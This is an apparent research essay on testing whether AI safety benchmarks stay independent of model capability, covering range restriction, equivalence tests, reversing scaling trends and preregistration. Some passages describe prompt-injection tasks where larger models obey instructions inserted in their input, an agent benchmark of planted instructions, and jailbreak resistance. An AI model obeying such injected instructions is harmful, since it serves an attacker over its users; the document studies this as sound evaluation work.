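Researchers can estimate the uncertainty in a correlation by drawing developers at random with replacement, keeping all of each one's models, recomputing the correlation and repeating. *Safety, or Just Capability?* did this for a correlation of +0.72 between two tests of harmful compliance, across 19 models from eight developers. The resulting interval ran from +0.17 to +0.97, whereas Fisher's formula, which treats the models as independent, gives roughly +0.4 to +0.9. Eight developers are too few for the resampled interval to be exact, but it reflects the uncertainty better than Fisher's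 does.

### When the models are too alike in ability

A correlation also depends on how widely the models differ in capability. Suppose safety rises with capability along a straight line, with some scatter around it. If a new set of models has the same line and the same scatter but only a fraction $u$ of the original spread in capability, the correlation changes from $r$ to

$$r'=\frac{u\,r}{\sqrt{1-r^2+u^2r^2}} .$$

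Correlation weakens when models span a narrower range of capability, an effect statisticians call range restriction. If $r$ is 0.5 and the spread in capability halves, the new correlation is $0.25/\sqrt{0.8125}$, or about 0.28. The slope is the same, so a given gain in capability still comes with the same gain in safety, but the scatter is larger relative to the overall trend.

This is a particular risk when the later models are all frontier models, since those released around the same time tend to be close in capability. A benchmark whose scores rise with capability can then look flat. Reporting the slope as well as the correlation helps, but halving the spread in capability doubles the slope's standard error, so measuring the slope equally well takes four times as many models.

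The range of models tested matters a good deal when reading *HearsayBench* (Iranmanesh, Lotfi and colleagues, 2026), which made a claim in October 2026 that has not yet been tested on newer models. *HearsayBench* contains 400 messages from fictional people asking for help, based on situations in United Nations and human rights reports. Each message hints at a constraint without naming it. In one, an undocumented girl whom traffickers force to beg in Tehran asks how to send money home. If she followed advice to approach the police, she could be detained. A language model scored the answers of 15 models from 1 to 5 on several qualities, including whether the person could act on the advice and whether following it would be safe.

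Under the heading "Safety Does Not Follow Capability", Iranmanesh and colleagues report that no model averaged above 3.08 for safety. They also compare models from the same developer. "Capability" rose by 0.71 points and safety fell by 0.09 from Claude Sonnet 4.6 to Claude Opus 4.8, but both rose from GPT-5.5 to GPT-6.1 Sol, capability by 1.42 and safety by 0.49.

The paper takes the term "capability" from the economist Amartya Sen and uses it to mean the feasibility of a model's advice, not the model's general ability. A test of flatness on later models would need a separate score for general ability. The correlation between the published averages for feasibility and safety also depends on which models are included. It is 0.92 across all 15 models, 0.65 among the 11 with the most feasible advice, and 0.29 among the top eight.

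Range restriction explains only part of this fall. The top eight models have a little over half the spread of the full set, so the formula predicts a correlation of about 0.79 if the line and the scatter around it stay the same. The relation may weaken among stronger models, as Iranmanesh and colleagues suggest, but eight models are too few to tell. The interval around 0.29 runs from −0.52 to +0.83, which includes 0.79.

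The four weakest models scored higher on safety than on feasibility. Iranmanesh and colleagues note that these models often said less, so their generic answers may have contained less dangerous advice. As with AutoGLM, part of a weak model's apparent safety may come from doing little.

### Why a non-significant correlation is not evidence of flatness

Researchers often call a correlation non-significant when its 95% interval includes zero. With eight models, this happens whenever the correlation is between about −0.71 and 0.71. If the true correlation were 0.5, a study of eight models would still get a non-significant result about three times in four. Treating such a result as evidence of independence gives benchmark makers an incentive to test fewer models, because a real correlation is easier to miss in a smaller sample.

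*AcademiClaw* (2026), which tested six models as agents on students' tasks, calls safety and quality of work "largely independent", partly because the correlation between them was non-significant for five of the six. But a separate p-value for each model implies that each correlation was calculated across one model's tasks. Such a correlation can show whether a model behaves more safely on tasks it does well, but not whether better models are safer.

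Other researchers have interpreted their null results more carefully. *Policy-Grounded Safety Evaluation of 20 Large Language Models* (2025) found no model significantly safer or less safe than the others, despite a 34-point gap between the highest and lowest average scores. It attributes the lack of significance to having only ten evaluations per model, not to the models being equally safe. *Safety, or Just Capability?* found no significant relation between three safety scores and success at ordinary tasks, after adjusting for knowledge. But with about 20 models, the study had an 80% chance of detecting a correlation only if the correlation was about 0.62 or larger. The researchers state that their null result "does not establish discriminant validity".

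To support a claim of flatness, the whole confidence interval for the correlation has to lie inside the margin that the benchmark's maker calls flat, which requires many more models than most of these studies had. With eight models and a margin of 0.4, no set of scores could have met that standard, because even an observed correlation of zero would have left an interval from −0.70 to +0.70.

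## How a flat relation can bend among more capable models

Even if a benchmark maker tests enough models to make sampling error negligible and finds a capability correlation of exactly zero, later models can still show a strong trend. The correlation covers only the tested models' range of capability, and even within that range it reduces the relation to one overall direction. For example, if safety falls with capability among the weaker half of the models and rises by the same amount among the stronger half, the correlation is zero. A later cohort entirely on the rising side would have a Spearman's correlation of 100%.

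A much gentler bend can matter too. Let capability $c$ follow a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 on the construction roster, and let the safety score be

$$S=\beta c^2+\varepsilon ,$$

where $\varepsilon$ is scatter unrelated to capability. The correlation between $S$ and $c$ is zero whatever the value of $\beta$. Now suppose that the curved term accounts for a fifth of the variance in safety, and that later models are 1.5 standard deviations more capable on average, with half the spread. Their correlation is about 0.47, or −0.47 if the curve opens downwards.

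A benchmark maker can look for such a bend by checking whether $c^2$ predicts safety. With 23 models, that check would miss the bend in this example about 40% of the time. No check on existing models can find a bend that starts at a capability level above that of the strongest model.

### A floor under the weaker models

Test theorists often describe a model's chance of passing an item with an S-shaped curve,

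$$p(c)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-a(c-b)}},$$

where $b$ is the item's difficulty and $a$ sets the steepness. The slope of the curve is $a\,p(1-p)$, which almost vanishes when $p$ is near 0 or 1. The curve is about 25 times as steep where models pass half the time as where they pass 1% of the time. A test that every model fails therefore looks unrelated to capability until some model gets close to passing. A safety test can also start at the ceiling, with weak models passing because they cannot do the harmful thing at all.

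Image recognition has a well-documented case. ImageNet is a collection of labelled photographs in 1,000 classes, and accuracy on it was long the standard measure of a vision model's ability. In *Natural Adversarial Examples*, Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues (2019) looked for ordinary photographs that such models reliably get wrong. They downloaded pictures from 200 of the classes and ran two versions of ResNet-50, a widely used network, on ten crops of each picture. They deleted a picture if either network classified any crop correctly or gave the correct class more than 15% confidence. Of 81,413 dragonfly photographs, 8,925 remained after this step. They then limited how often the same confusion could appear and chose clear images by hand, which left 80 dragonfly photographs. The final dataset, ImageNet-A, has 7,500 images, and they estimated human accuracy on it at about 90%.

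*Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) plots models' accuracy on ImageNet-A against their accuracy on ordinary ImageNet pictures of the same 200 classes. The plot bends sharply at ResNet-50. Models with lower ImageNet accuracy than ResNet-50 scored close to chance, which is 0.5%. Above ResNet-50, each additional point of ImageNet accuracy came with at least eight more points on ImageNet-A. On test sets that nobody had filtered against a model, the initial drop in accuracy was smaller, but later models closed the gap slowly.

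In 2024 Ren and colleagues found a 97.9% correlation between ImageNet-A and ImageNet accuracy across 63 vision models. Most of those models were newer than the dataset, so their scores mainly fall on the steep part of the curve, after the bend. Testing only the weaker models would have shown almost no slope. Spearman's correlation might still have been clear, because small differences in ImageNet-A score could have ranked the models in the same order as their ImageNet accuracy. With 7,500 images, a score near 0.5% has a standard error of only about 0.08 points. Rank correlation can therefore reveal a relation to capability near a floor even when the slope is almost flat.

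The knee sits at ResNet-50 because of a selection effect, since ResNet-50 was used to filter the images. But chance errors in the filtering networks explain little of the later rise. When Hendrycks and colleagues trained a new ResNet-50 from scratch, it scored 2.17%, which shows that the images were hard for networks of that kind. A fresh copy would have done much better if the filter had mostly caught images that two particular networks got wrong by chance.

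Changes in design and training account for much of the climb. A larger network of the same type, ResNet-152, reached 6.1%. A ResNet-50 pretrained on about ten times as much labelled data reached 11.4%, and DeiT-base, a vision transformer trained with heavy data augmentation, reached 28.2%. The steep line above the knee therefore reflects both size and several years of other improvements, and nobody could have predicted its slope from the weaker models.

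Language tests have followed a similar course. The makers of Swag, a test of commonsense inference, filtered it against existing models. At its launch, the best model scored 59% and a human expert scored 85%. Taori and colleagues recount that the language model BERT reached 86% two months later. ANLI tests whether models can tell if one statement follows from another, using examples that people wrote to fool the best models of the time, such as BERT and its successor RoBERTa. Its capability correlation among the 2024 chat models was 81.5%.

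Ren and colleagues remark that ImageNet-A and ANLI may have measured something distinct in earlier models, but now look much like measures of overall performance. The bend in the relation makes this plausible for ImageNet-A, but it remains a guess for ANLI because they don't report how ANLI correlated with capability in earlier models.

### Trends that reverse

TruthfulQA scores at first had a negative relation with model size, but later had a strong positive relation with capability. Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021) built *TruthfulQA* from 817 questions that some people answer wrongly because of a common misconception, such as what happens if you smash a mirror. They tested a first batch on the largest GPT-3 model (175 billion parameters) and kept the 437 questions that it didn't consistently answer correctly. They then used what they had learned about the questions the model got wrong to write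 another 380, which they didn't test on it.

Larger models were less truthful. Human judges rated 37.0% of the smallest GPT-3 model's answers as true, but only 20.4% of the largest model's. The average truth scores, on a scale from 0 to 1, show how much the filtering contributed. The last column is the difference between the other two.

| GPT-3 parameters | All 817 questions | 380 unfiltered | 437 filtered |
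|---|---|---|---|
| 350 million | 0.33 | 0.38 | 0.29 |
| 1.3 billion | 0.31 | 0.32 | 0.30 |
| 6.7 billion | 0.24 | 0.26 | 0.22 |
| 175 billion | 0.21 | 0.28 | 0.14 |

On the unfiltered questions, the largest model scores slightly above the next size down. On the filtered ones it scores well below that model, as expected, because it served as the filter. Filtering therefore exaggerated the decline at the top, but scores on the unfiltered questions still fall by about 0.09 from the smallest model to the largest. GPT-Neo/J, a separate model family not used for filtering, shows a similar fall on those questions, from 0.38 to 0.29. Lin and colleagues also changed one to three words in each question to turn it into plain trivia. Larger models did better on these versions, so odd phrasing was not the main cause of the decline.

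Newer models soon broke the pattern. An appendix to the paper reports that, at large sizes, DeepMind's Gopher, OpenAI's InstructGPT and models from Anthropic improved with size on the multiple-choice version of the test. The Anthropic result is the most informative about the cause. Anthropic had trained its model to behave as if it always had a prompt encouraging helpful, honest and harmless answers. Without that step, the model followed the original downward trend, so the training, rather than size alone, reversed the trend in this case.

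The early recovery gave little indication of how strongly TruthfulQA would later correlate with capability. Lin and colleagues extended InstructGPT's trend in a straight line and calculated that a model with $10^{20}$ parameters would score only 48%, though they expected faster progress in practice. By 2024, TruthfulQA had a capability correlation of 81.2% among chat models and 69.7% among base models, so chat fine-tuning cannot be the whole explanation. But those base models were trained on different and much larger datasets than GPT-3 was, and the datasets may have included text about TruthfulQA, which had been public for over two years.

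The scoring also changed between the two measurements. The 2021 headline figures come from full-sentence answers, and an answer such as "No comment" counts as true. This favoured small models, which gave more uninformative answers. Only 73% of the smallest GPT-3 model's answers were informative, compared with 98% of the largest model's. The share of answers that were both true and informative didn't fall with size: it was 14% for the smallest model and 18% for the largest.

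The 2024 figures come from a multiple-choice format in which the model picks the single true answer. Larger models also did worse on the multiple-choice version in 2021, though with a different scoring formula, so format alone doesn't explain the reversal. The 2021 study compared model sizes within a family, whereas Ren and colleagues ranked models from many families by capability.

The Inverse Scaling Prize, a contest described in *Inverse Scaling* (McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2023), collected tasks on which larger GPT-3 models did worse. The organisers then ran the tasks on private models from Anthropic and DeepMind, to catch entries whose trend appeared only in GPT-3. Eleven of 99 submissions won prizes. One winning task, NeQA, adds "not" to ordinary questions, so that the right answer to "A beagle is not a type of" is "pigeon" rather than "dog". Smaller models did about as well as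 chance, while larger ones tended to answer "dog".

In *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped*, Wei, Kim and colleagues (2022) ran the eleven tasks on four sizes of Google's PaLM. The largest took about five times as much computation to train as any model in the contest. Scores fell and then rose again on six tasks, kept falling on four, and rose throughout on one.

The count of six overstates the recovery, because a U-shaped curve need not return to where it began. McKenzie and colleagues point out that the larger PaLM models still scored below the small ones on three of the six tasks, and their results show the same for a fourth. They describe only two tasks as strongly U-shaped, one on rounding to significant figures and one on judging bets by their odds instead of their outcomes. GPT-4 was nearly perfect on two of the five tasks for which they had results, but it scored lower than every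 GPT-3 model on Memo Trap, which asks for an unusual ending to a famous phrase.

Wei and colleagues suggest that a task of this kind contains an easier "distractor" task. In their explanation, small models can do neither task, medium-sized models do the distractor, and large models do the intended task. The explanation fits NeQA well, but they call it speculative and did not test it.

Selection probably contributed to some reversals. Entrants searched for tasks on which GPT-3 got worse with size, so some of the trends they found would weaken on other models through regression to the mean. Testing on private models was a good safeguard against this, and most of the downward trends appeared in most model families. The exception is Repetitive Algebra, where results varied widely between families. It is also the task on which PaLM improved throughout. Differences in training are a weaker explanation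 here than for TruthfulQA, because the PaLM models shared a training procedure and differed mainly in scale.

The question format also affected the curve. The count of six comes from a later version of the PaLM study, which used the contest's exact prompts and scoring, whereas the first version used modified prompts. When Wei and colleagues added one solved example to each prompt, the curves for all four tasks where scores had kept falling became U-shaped or flat. They also tried an example with its reasoning written out, and let the models write their answers instead of comparing the probabilities of fixed options. PaLM then scored almost 100% at every size on Modus Tollens, a test of one rule of logic. A benchmark maker using that format would have found no relation between score and size on this task, although the contest's format produced a steep decline.

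On some tasks, performance improves with scale and then gets worse. In the contest's Prompt Injection task, a model has to repeat or capitalise sentences and ignore any instructions they contain. Performance improved up to about $10^{21}$ training operations and then declined in every model family. The likely reason is that small models couldn't do the basic task, medium-sized ones could, and large ones understood the inserted instruction well enough to obey it. Among large models, those with additional training to follow instructions did worst.

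This task is the closest of the eleven to a safety benchmark. A benchmark maker who tested models on both sides of the peak could have found a correlation near zero between score and capability. The score depends on the probability a model gives to the right continuation, so part of the decline could come from larger models being more confident when wrong.

### Trends that cancel in the total

A total score can also stay level while the scores on its parts change. Wu and Lo (2024), in *U-shaped and Inverted-U Scaling behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, studied tests on which models seem not to improve over a wide range of sizes and then improve suddenly. They ran 56 models on MMLU's 14,042 questions and five other tests. They scored each question as $-(p-1)^2$, where $p$ is the probability a model gives to the correct option, which is a finer measure than right or wrong.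 They grouped the questions by difficulty and plotted each group's score against training compute.

Scores on hard questions fell and then rose, while scores on easy questions rose, fell, and then rose steadily. Below a certain amount of compute, these changes roughly offset each other, so the overall score barely changed. It began to climb at about the point where scores on easy questions started their steady rise.

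Hard questions often contained a trap like the one in NeQA. For example, one MMLU item asks where heat "doesn't flow from", and small models gave the correct answer the lowest probability of the four options, apparently because they overlooked the negation.

The sorting may have produced part of the pattern. Wu and Lo measured difficulty by the average score of the models below the turning point, and then plotted the same models' scores. Very small models give every option a similar probability, so they score similarly on all questions. Somewhat larger models give one option a much higher probability, and that option is right on some questions and wrong on others. The questions they get wrong end up in the hard group, and those they get right end up in the easy group. Scores then fall with model size in the hard group and rise in the easy group, even if the larger models are no more accurate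 overall.

This cannot explain why scores on easy questions later fell, or why scores on both groups rose among larger models that were not used to sort the questions. Training is harder to rule out as an explanation, because the 56 models differ in more than compute.

Wu and Lo used this finding to make a forecast. They fitted separate curves to the easy and hard questions using only models below the turning point, extended both curves upward, and averaged them. On three tests, this predicted the rise beyond the turning point better than a single S-shaped curve fitted to total accuracy. But they had seen the stronger models' results when they located the turning point by eye, and they chose the type of curve to suit the shapes they had observed. A forecaster with only the weaker models' results would not have had this information to guide either choice.

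A pooled safety score can hide opposing trends, as it might if it combined HarmBench with OR-Bench-Hard. In an invented example, half the items test whether a model recognises a disguised harmful request, and scores on them rise from 50% to 90% as capability grows. The other half test whether it refrains from an attack that weak models cannot carry out, and scores on them fall from 90% to 50%. The gains and losses cancel, so the overall score is 70% for every model. In the next generation, recognition can rise by at most 10 points, to 100%. If it does and restraint falls by another 30 points, the overall score drops to 60%.

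Benchmark makers can watch for this by publishing a capability correlation for each group of items as well as for the total score. Grouping items by content, rather than by how models scored on them, avoids the sorting problem.

### Attacks that did not follow the pattern

Some older tests have not become measures of capability. Projected gradient descent (PGD) uses a vision model's own gradients to find small changes to an image that make the model misclassify it. PGD predates ImageNet-A, yet in 2024 Ren and colleagues measured a correlation of −41.8% between ImageNet accuracy and resistance to PGD. Among chat models, resistance to GCG jailbreaks, which also rely on gradients, had a weak negative correlation with capability. Ren and colleagues suggest that fixed adversarial datasets may be more likely to become capability tests than attacks that adapt to the model.

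The contrast with ImageNet-A is weaker than it appears, because the PGD result comes from a different set of models. Nearly all had undergone adversarial training, meaning they were trained on attacked images, and 52 of the 64 listed are versions of four networks, differing mainly in the strength of the attack used in training. Training against stronger attacks usually makes a model more resistant to attack but less accurate on ordinary images, which by itself would produce a negative correlation. Standard models might have given a different correlation.

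Adaptation does not explain the GCG result either. The study used attack strings that HarmBench's makers had generated in advance and applied to every model, so the test was as fixed as ImageNet-A. A likelier reason is that resistance to jailbreaks depends on how a developer trains a model to refuse, and that training does not necessarily improve as the model's general ability does.

These cases don't show how often a flat relation bends among more capable models. ImageNet-A, TruthfulQA and the prize tasks are a poor sample because they are well known partly for their surprising trends. TruthfulQA and the prize tasks, which make up most of the cases, also began with clear negative trends rather than flat ones. Nobody measured the capability correlation in any of these cases both at launch and on later models, using the same scoring and the same capability benchmarks.

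## Writing the claim as a dated prediction that can fail

Before any later models exist, a benchmark's maker can decide what to measure on them and which results would count against the claim that the benchmark is independent of capability. For example, the maker might predict that among models first released between 1 March 2027 and 31 August 2028, Spearman's correlation between version 1.0 of the benchmark and version 1.0 of the capability score will lie between −0.4 and 0.4. This prediction still leaves many choices open, and a maker who settles them after seeing the results can often find a version that shows little correlation.

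### Freezing the benchmark

The benchmark's maker first publishes the final list of items. If the items have to stay private, the maker can publish a cryptographic hash of the list instead, a short code that would no longer match if anyone altered the list. The record must also include the exact prompts, the tools models may use, the sampling settings and the number of attempts per item.

The scoring rule can matter as much as the test items. R-Judge, one of the benchmarks in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, asks models whether records of AI agents' actions are unsafe. Across 20 models, the share of harmless records that a model recognised as harmless correlated only 0.16 with MMLU. R-Judge's official score, calculated from the same answers, correlated 0.76. A benchmark maker who chose between the two scores after seeing these results could present R-Judge as either unrelated to capability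 or a test of it.

Many benchmarks use another language model as the scorer, and companies update and withdraw their models. A maker can keep a copy of an open-weight scorer. With a commercial one, the maker should at least store every raw answer, so that they can re-score the old answers with a replacement and measure how far the scores move. It also helps to rerun a few open-weight models from the construction roster alongside the new ones, because a change in their scores means that something in the procedure has changed.

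### Keeping the capability score fixed

Ren and colleagues' capability score depends on which models are in the table. For each capability benchmark $k$, the table supplies a mean $\mu_k$, a standard deviation $\sigma_k$ and a weight $w_k$. To freeze the score, the maker saves these numbers from the construction roster and applies them to every new model:

$$c_{\text{new}}=\sum_k w_k\,\frac{x_k-\mu_k}{\sigma_k}.$$

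Refitting the principal component on new models changes the means, standard deviations and weights. New means shift every model's score equally and leave correlations alone, but new standard deviations and weights can change the order of the models. If all the later models score between 95% and 97% on MMLU, rescaling within that group gives those scores a variance of 1, so differences that are mostly noise count as much as real differences on a harder test. If the capability correlation then changes, nobody can tell whether the safety scores or the capability score caused it. The effect may be small. In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, rescaling capability on old and new models together moved one correlation only from −0.44 to −0.45. But a benchmark maker who is allowed to refit can also try several versions and keep the one whose correlation is closest to zero.

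A frozen component has the opposite weakness, because it becomes less informative as models improve. Ren and colleagues' twelve benchmarks include MMLU and GSM8K, on which strong models now score close to the maximum. Once the capability score stops separating models, much of its remaining variation is noise, which weakens correlations. If only half the variance in the capability score is real, a true correlation of 0.5 will appear as about 0.35, so a benchmark could pass the test just because the capability score is noisy.

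A linked scale avoids this by placing models tested on different benchmarks on the same scale. The best-known is the research group Epoch AI's Epoch Capabilities Index, which applies the approach of *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025). According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, a model's expected score on a benchmark follows the same S-shaped curve that test theorists use for single test questions, with a difficulty and a slope for each benchmark. Epoch can add harder benchmarks as easier ones stop distinguishing between models. It includes a model only if at least four of its benchmark scores lie between 0.1 and 0.9, where scores are most informative.

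The published index can change, however. Epoch AI estimates all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together, and warns in its *FAQ* that a model's value may shift slightly even when its own data have not changed. Epoch fixes the units by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 130 and GPT-5 to 150, but a correlation doesn't depend on units, and other models can still change rank.

Fixed-parameter equating extends a scale without re-estimating the old part. Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, used it to track how fast AI prices have fallen for a given level of capability. Zhu first fitted ten "anchor" benchmarks that linked older and newer models, then held their difficulties and slopes fixed while estimating everything else. A safety benchmark's maker could save a dated copy of Epoch's difficulties and slopes, use those values to place each later model on the capability scale, and add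 new capability benchmarks only by a rule written in advance.

Any fault in the anchors then carries over to the new models. Of the nine anchors that Zhu could test, six behaved differently for models released in different years, as would be expected if some developers had trained on the questions. Dropping those six hardly changed the order of 496 models (rank correlation 0.998 between the two versions). But it roughly halved the estimated effect of capability on price, from 1.00 to 0.48 in log price per standard deviation, when Zhu took the capability estimates at face value. A rank correlation is therefore much less sensitive to the choice of anchors than a slope. However, the 496 models varied very widely in ability, and twenty frontier models with similar scores could easily change places.

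A linked scale with frozen parameters seems the better main measure for a prediction a year or two ahead. The frozen principal component is still a useful check if the later models include enough weaker ones.

### Correlation, slope and margin

Ren and colleagues point out that a benchmark is easy to use for safetywashing when both its correlation with capability and its slope are high. Unlike the correlation, the slope doesn't weaken when the models are close in ability, but it depends heavily on how the capability scale is spaced. The correlation is the natural choice for the main claim because it defines "capability-flat" and is easier to compare across benchmarks. The slope can have its own margin, such as 3 percentage points of safety per standard deviation of capability.

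The maker also has to write down how the two results combine. If the claim requires both tests to pass, each can keep its usual 5% error rate, because a lucky pass on one is not enough. If passing either test is enough, the maker has two chances of a lucky pass and should halve each test's error rate to 2.5%.

The equivalence margin, which is the largest correlation in either direction that still counts as independence from capability, needs a justification. One way to choose it is to consider how often the more capable of two randomly picked models would also be the safer one. If the two scores are jointly normal with correlation $\rho$, the probability is $\tfrac12+\arcsin(\rho)/\pi$. This gives 56% for a correlation of 0.2, 60% for 0.3 and 63% for 0.4, compared with 50% for no correlation.

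Where theory gives no guidance, *Equivalence Tests* (Lakens, 2017) suggests setting the margin at the smallest effect that the available sample can reliably test. This suits psychologists who want to get started, but it is a poor rule for flatness because benchmark makers would get a wider margin by testing fewer models. With 20 models, the margin would be about 0.61, almost as large as the 62.1% capability correlation that Ren and colleagues measured for Chatbot Arena, a ranking based on users' votes, and classed as high.

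A claim of independence needs a margin on both sides, but a benchmark maker who worries only about safetywashing can set one on the positive side alone. With a margin of 0.4, the one-sided test takes about 38 models instead of 51.

### Testing for equivalence

Since a non-significant correlation is no evidence of flatness, the maker needs an equivalence test. It starts from the assumption that the correlation is at least as large as the margin, and the data have to rule this out. The usual method, two one-sided tests, does so separately for each side. With margin $\delta$, observed correlation $r$ and $n$ independent models, Fisher's transformation gives

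$$Z_L=\big(\operatorname{artanh} r+\operatorname{artanh}\delta\big)\sqrt{n-3},\qquad Z_U=\big(\operatorname{artanh} r-\operatorname{artanh}\delta\big)\sqrt{n-3}.$$

The benchmark passes if $Z_L$ is above 1.645, which rules out correlations of $-\delta$ or lower, and $Z_U$ is below −1.645, which rules out correlations of $\delta$ or higher. This is the same as requiring the whole 90% confidence interval to lie between $-\delta$ and $\delta$. The interval is 90% rather than 95% because each of the two one-sided tests uses a 5% significance level.

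To have an 80% chance of passing when the true correlation is zero, a maker needs about

$$n=3+\left(\frac{1.645+1.282}{\operatorname{artanh}\delta}\right)^2$$

independent models. The 1.645 limits false passes to 5%, and the 1.282 allows a truly flat benchmark to miss on each side 10% of the time.

| Margin | Fewest models that could pass | Models for an 80% chance, if the true correlation is 0 | The same, if it is 0.1 |
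|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 69 | 212 | 593 |
| 0.3 | 32 | 93 | 145 |
| 0.4 | 19 | 51 | 64 |
| 0.5 | 12 | 32 | 36 |

The figures for margins of 0.2 and 0.3 agree with those that Shieh (2021) calculated and checked by simulation in *Improved procedures and computer programs for equivalence assessment of correlation coefficients*. The last column matters for filtered benchmarks, which rarely have a true correlation of exactly zero. If the true correlation is 0.2 and the margin is 0.3, the number needed rises to 546.

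Two adjustments raise the number of models needed. First, Spearman's correlation is slightly noisier than Pearson's. The R function *corsum_test* applies a standard correction for this, which increases the variance by 6% and raises the requirement from 93 models to 98, or from 51 to 54. Second, models from the same developer tend to be similar. If this similarity inflates the variance by a factor of 1.75, a test that needs 51 independent models would need about 87 actual ones.

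### When too few models exist

With 20 independent models, the 90% interval around an observed correlation of zero is about ±0.38, so no result could pass with a margin of 0.3. With a margin of 0.4, the observed correlation would have to be within about 0.025 of zero, and a benchmark whose true correlation with capability is zero would pass only 8% of the time.

Waiting for more models can take a long time. *The Growing Pains of Frontier Models* (Amin, 2026) reports coding and science scores for 34 frontier models released from June 2024 to March 2026. Its stricter core set, with one model per release and no unverified scores, has only 23. At the core set's rate, 51 models would take about four years. Reaching 51 would be much quicker with smaller and open-weight models (Zhu's capability scale covers 782 models), as long as the claim is about models in general and not only the frontier. A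 maker who plans to check the result twice while waiting should test at 2.5% each time, because each check adds another chance of a false pass.

Shieh proposes a different test because two one-sided tests are stricter than they need to be in small samples. With 20 models and a margin of 0.4, they would falsely pass a benchmark whose true correlation is at the margin less than 2% of the time. Shieh's test raises that rate to the full 5% allowed, which increases a flat benchmark's chance of passing from 8% to about 22%. But it would also pass an observed correlation of 0.06, which is odd because the 90% interval extends to 0.43, past the margin. With very few models, a pass also means almost nothing. In Shieh's simulations with 25 observations and a margin of 0.1, a true correlation of zero passed 5.3% of the time, hardly more often than one at the margin.

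A Bayesian analysis can add prior information, which the textbook chapter *Equivalence Testing and Interval Hypotheses* describes as especially useful when data are scarce. The prior would be fairer if it came from models that weren't used to choose the items. The correlation on the construction roster is the obvious choice, but filtering pushed it towards zero, so using it would carry the selection error into the new result.

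Combining several cohorts is more promising. The maker computes $\operatorname{artanh} r$ within each cohort and averages the results, giving each a weight of $n-3$. Three cohorts of 20 provide as much information as a single cohort of 54, enough for a margin of 0.4. The average could conceal a correlation that rises from one cohort to the next, so the maker has to report the separate results beside it. A maker who can't wait for this much data can publish the interval without the claim.

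### Choosing the later cohort

Selecting models by release date leaves the least room for choice. The cohort is every eligible model first released to the public between two dates, both after the benchmark's maker froze the items and the analysis. Some of these models will have finished training before the freeze. They are useful because their developers cannot have trained on items that were still unpublished.

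The rule also has to define which developers count, for example all those with a model on a named leaderboard on a given day. A cap on the number of models per developer keeps a developer with many models from dominating the result. The maker should set in advance how to choose among a developer's models, such as by taking the first and last released, and the smallest spread in capability that will make the test worth running.

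Many models come in several versions, or with settings that let them reason for longer. Counting each one as a new model inflates $n$ without adding much information. The settings also affect scores. Amin found that switching GPT-5.4 to a higher reasoning setting moved it 7.8 percentage points relative to the usual relation between coding and science scores. The safety and capability tests should therefore use the same setting. Epoch's public index doesn't guarantee this. *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index with human* notes that Epoch takes each model's best score on each benchmark, so a maker who ran the safety test at the default setting could be comparing it with capability results from a different one.

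Exclusions should depend only on technical failure, such as an interface that stops responding or too many answers that the scorer cannot read. A refusal is a result and has to stay in. For its later models, *Safety, or Just Capability?* fixed exclusion rules that used only each run's technical records, so a model's safety score could not affect whether it counted. Such rules can still distort the cohort if weak models produce more unreadable answers. On InjecAgent, a test of whether agents obey instructions planted in their data, the share of valid answers ranged from 38.7% to 100%. The researchers therefore also recalculated the results twice, counting every invalid answer first as safe and then as unsafe. A maker could require the benchmark to pass under both counts.

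If nearly every later model scores 99% on a safety benchmark, the scores will probably show little correlation with capability because they barely vary. The maker can declare in advance that the test is void if, say, more than a third of the models score within two points of the maximum. The exact cut-off matters, because Zhu found that strong models had exhausted one capability benchmark with a cut-off of 2 points from the ceiling, three with 5 points and six with 10.

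The benchmark's maker should report results for the later models separately from those for the models used to build the benchmark. Suppose capability and safety scores have a correlation of zero across 23 old models and 0.5 across 20 new ones. If the two groups have similar averages and spreads, the pooled correlation is about 0.23, which looks reassuring. Pooling can also create a correlation that neither group has. If the scores are uncorrelated within two groups of equal size, but the new models are on average two standard deviations more capable and one standard deviation safer, the pooled correlation is about 0.32. That newer models are safer is useful to know, but the prediction was about whether the more capable new models are safer than the other new models.

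### Registering the prediction

Preregistration means putting the prediction and the planned analysis in a public, independently timestamped record before the data exist. It is common in psychology and medicine, where researchers file forms with services such as the Open Science Framework. *Pre-registration for Predictive Modeling* (Hofman, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues, 2023) adapts it to machine learning with a two-part form. Researchers complete the first part before they train a model, stating the question, the data and the measure of success. They complete the second before they evaluate the model on the test data, describing the finished model, any changes of plan and whether they have already seen that data.

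For a safety benchmark, the maker would write the first part before filtering the items, listing the candidate items, the construction roster, the models held back from that roster and the selection rule. The maker would write the second part once the items are final, fixing the capability score, the margin, the cohort rule and the test date. The second part should also state whether the maker has had early access to any model that might enter the cohort.

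Hofman and colleagues tried the form with six doctoral students, who built models to predict depression in teenagers. When the researchers asked the students what they would do if the test result was worse than expected, three described going back to the test data, for example by changing the model and testing again. A benchmark maker who finds an unwelcome correlation among later models faces similar temptations, such as changing the scorer or finding a reason to drop a model that doesn't fit the claim.

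An outside service, such as a code repository's host, has to confirm when the record arrived. Hofman and colleagues suggest that saving the forms in a repository could be enough, but authors can set the date on their own entries. *Safety, or Just Capability?* recorded its hypotheses and rules before each stage, but it calls all its analyses exploratory because the notes had no independent timestamp and the researchers planned later stages after seeing earlier results.

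Plans sometimes have to change, and registration makes the changes visible. Zhu's rule kept August 2026 in the price index, but after looking at the data, Zhu excluded that month because its prices came from a different source. This reduced the estimated annual fall in log prices from 0.73 to 0.51. Zhu reports both figures so readers can judge the decision.

Hofman and colleagues discuss two criticisms of preregistration. Szollosi and colleagues (2020) object that it often does nothing about weak theory, which they see as the larger problem. This objection applies here because if a benchmark's maker cannot explain why later models should show no trend, a pass with one cohort gives little reason to expect a pass with the next. Devezer and colleagues (2020) argue that reusing data is not always harmful, so a blanket rule against it is too crude. They are right about exploration, and a maker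 can explore old models freely, but their argument doesn't help someone who wants to announce that a prediction came true.

Flatness claims need registration even though new models arrive all the time. Hofman and colleagues expect registration to be most useful where new data are hard to get, since a steady supply of new data will expose overfitting sooner or later. But new models will expose a false claim only if its maker has fixed what would count as false. Someone who can still change the capability score, the margin and the cohort can adjust them instead of admitting that the claim failed.

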